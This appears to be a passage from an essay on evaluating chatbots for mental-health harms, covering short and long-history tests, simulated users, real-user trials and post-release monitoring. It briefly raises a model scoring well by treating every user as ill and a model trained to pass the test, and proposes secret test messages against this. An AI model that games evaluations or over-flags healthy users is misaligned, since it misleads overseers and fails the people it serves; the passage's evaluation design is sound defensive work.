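A developer could start by testing single messages, which need little enough computing to run on every new version of the model. The test should include alarming-sounding messages from healthy people, so that a model cannot score well by treating everyone as ill. The developer should also keep some messages secret to make it harder to train a model for the test.

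The same messages could then follow histories of 20, 100 and 400 messages. Using both harmless and delusional histories at each length would separate the effect of length from that of content. At least some of the histories should come from many different people.

The developer would test with simulated users next, because the model's replies can then change the course of the conversation. Most runs could be short, and a smaller number could continue for hundreds of turns to check that the short ones rank models correctly. The developer should also test the finished product over a series of sessions with memory on, both before a major release and whenever the memory system changes.

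Researchers should test changes intended to affect attachment or time spent, such as a warmer personality or a new break reminder, in a trial with real users. The trial should last at least several weeks and measure sleep, time with other people and difficulty stopping, as well as satisfaction with the chatbot. Researchers would need a rule for ending it early if participants got worse.

After release, the developer should track warning signs by turn, session and total use, and give independent researchers secure access to the results. Clinicians and families need a way to report cases that the monitoring misses. If a single message reproduces a reported failure, the developer should add that message to the short tests for the next version. If the failure appears only after 300 messages or in the tenth session, the developer should add it to the longer tests.
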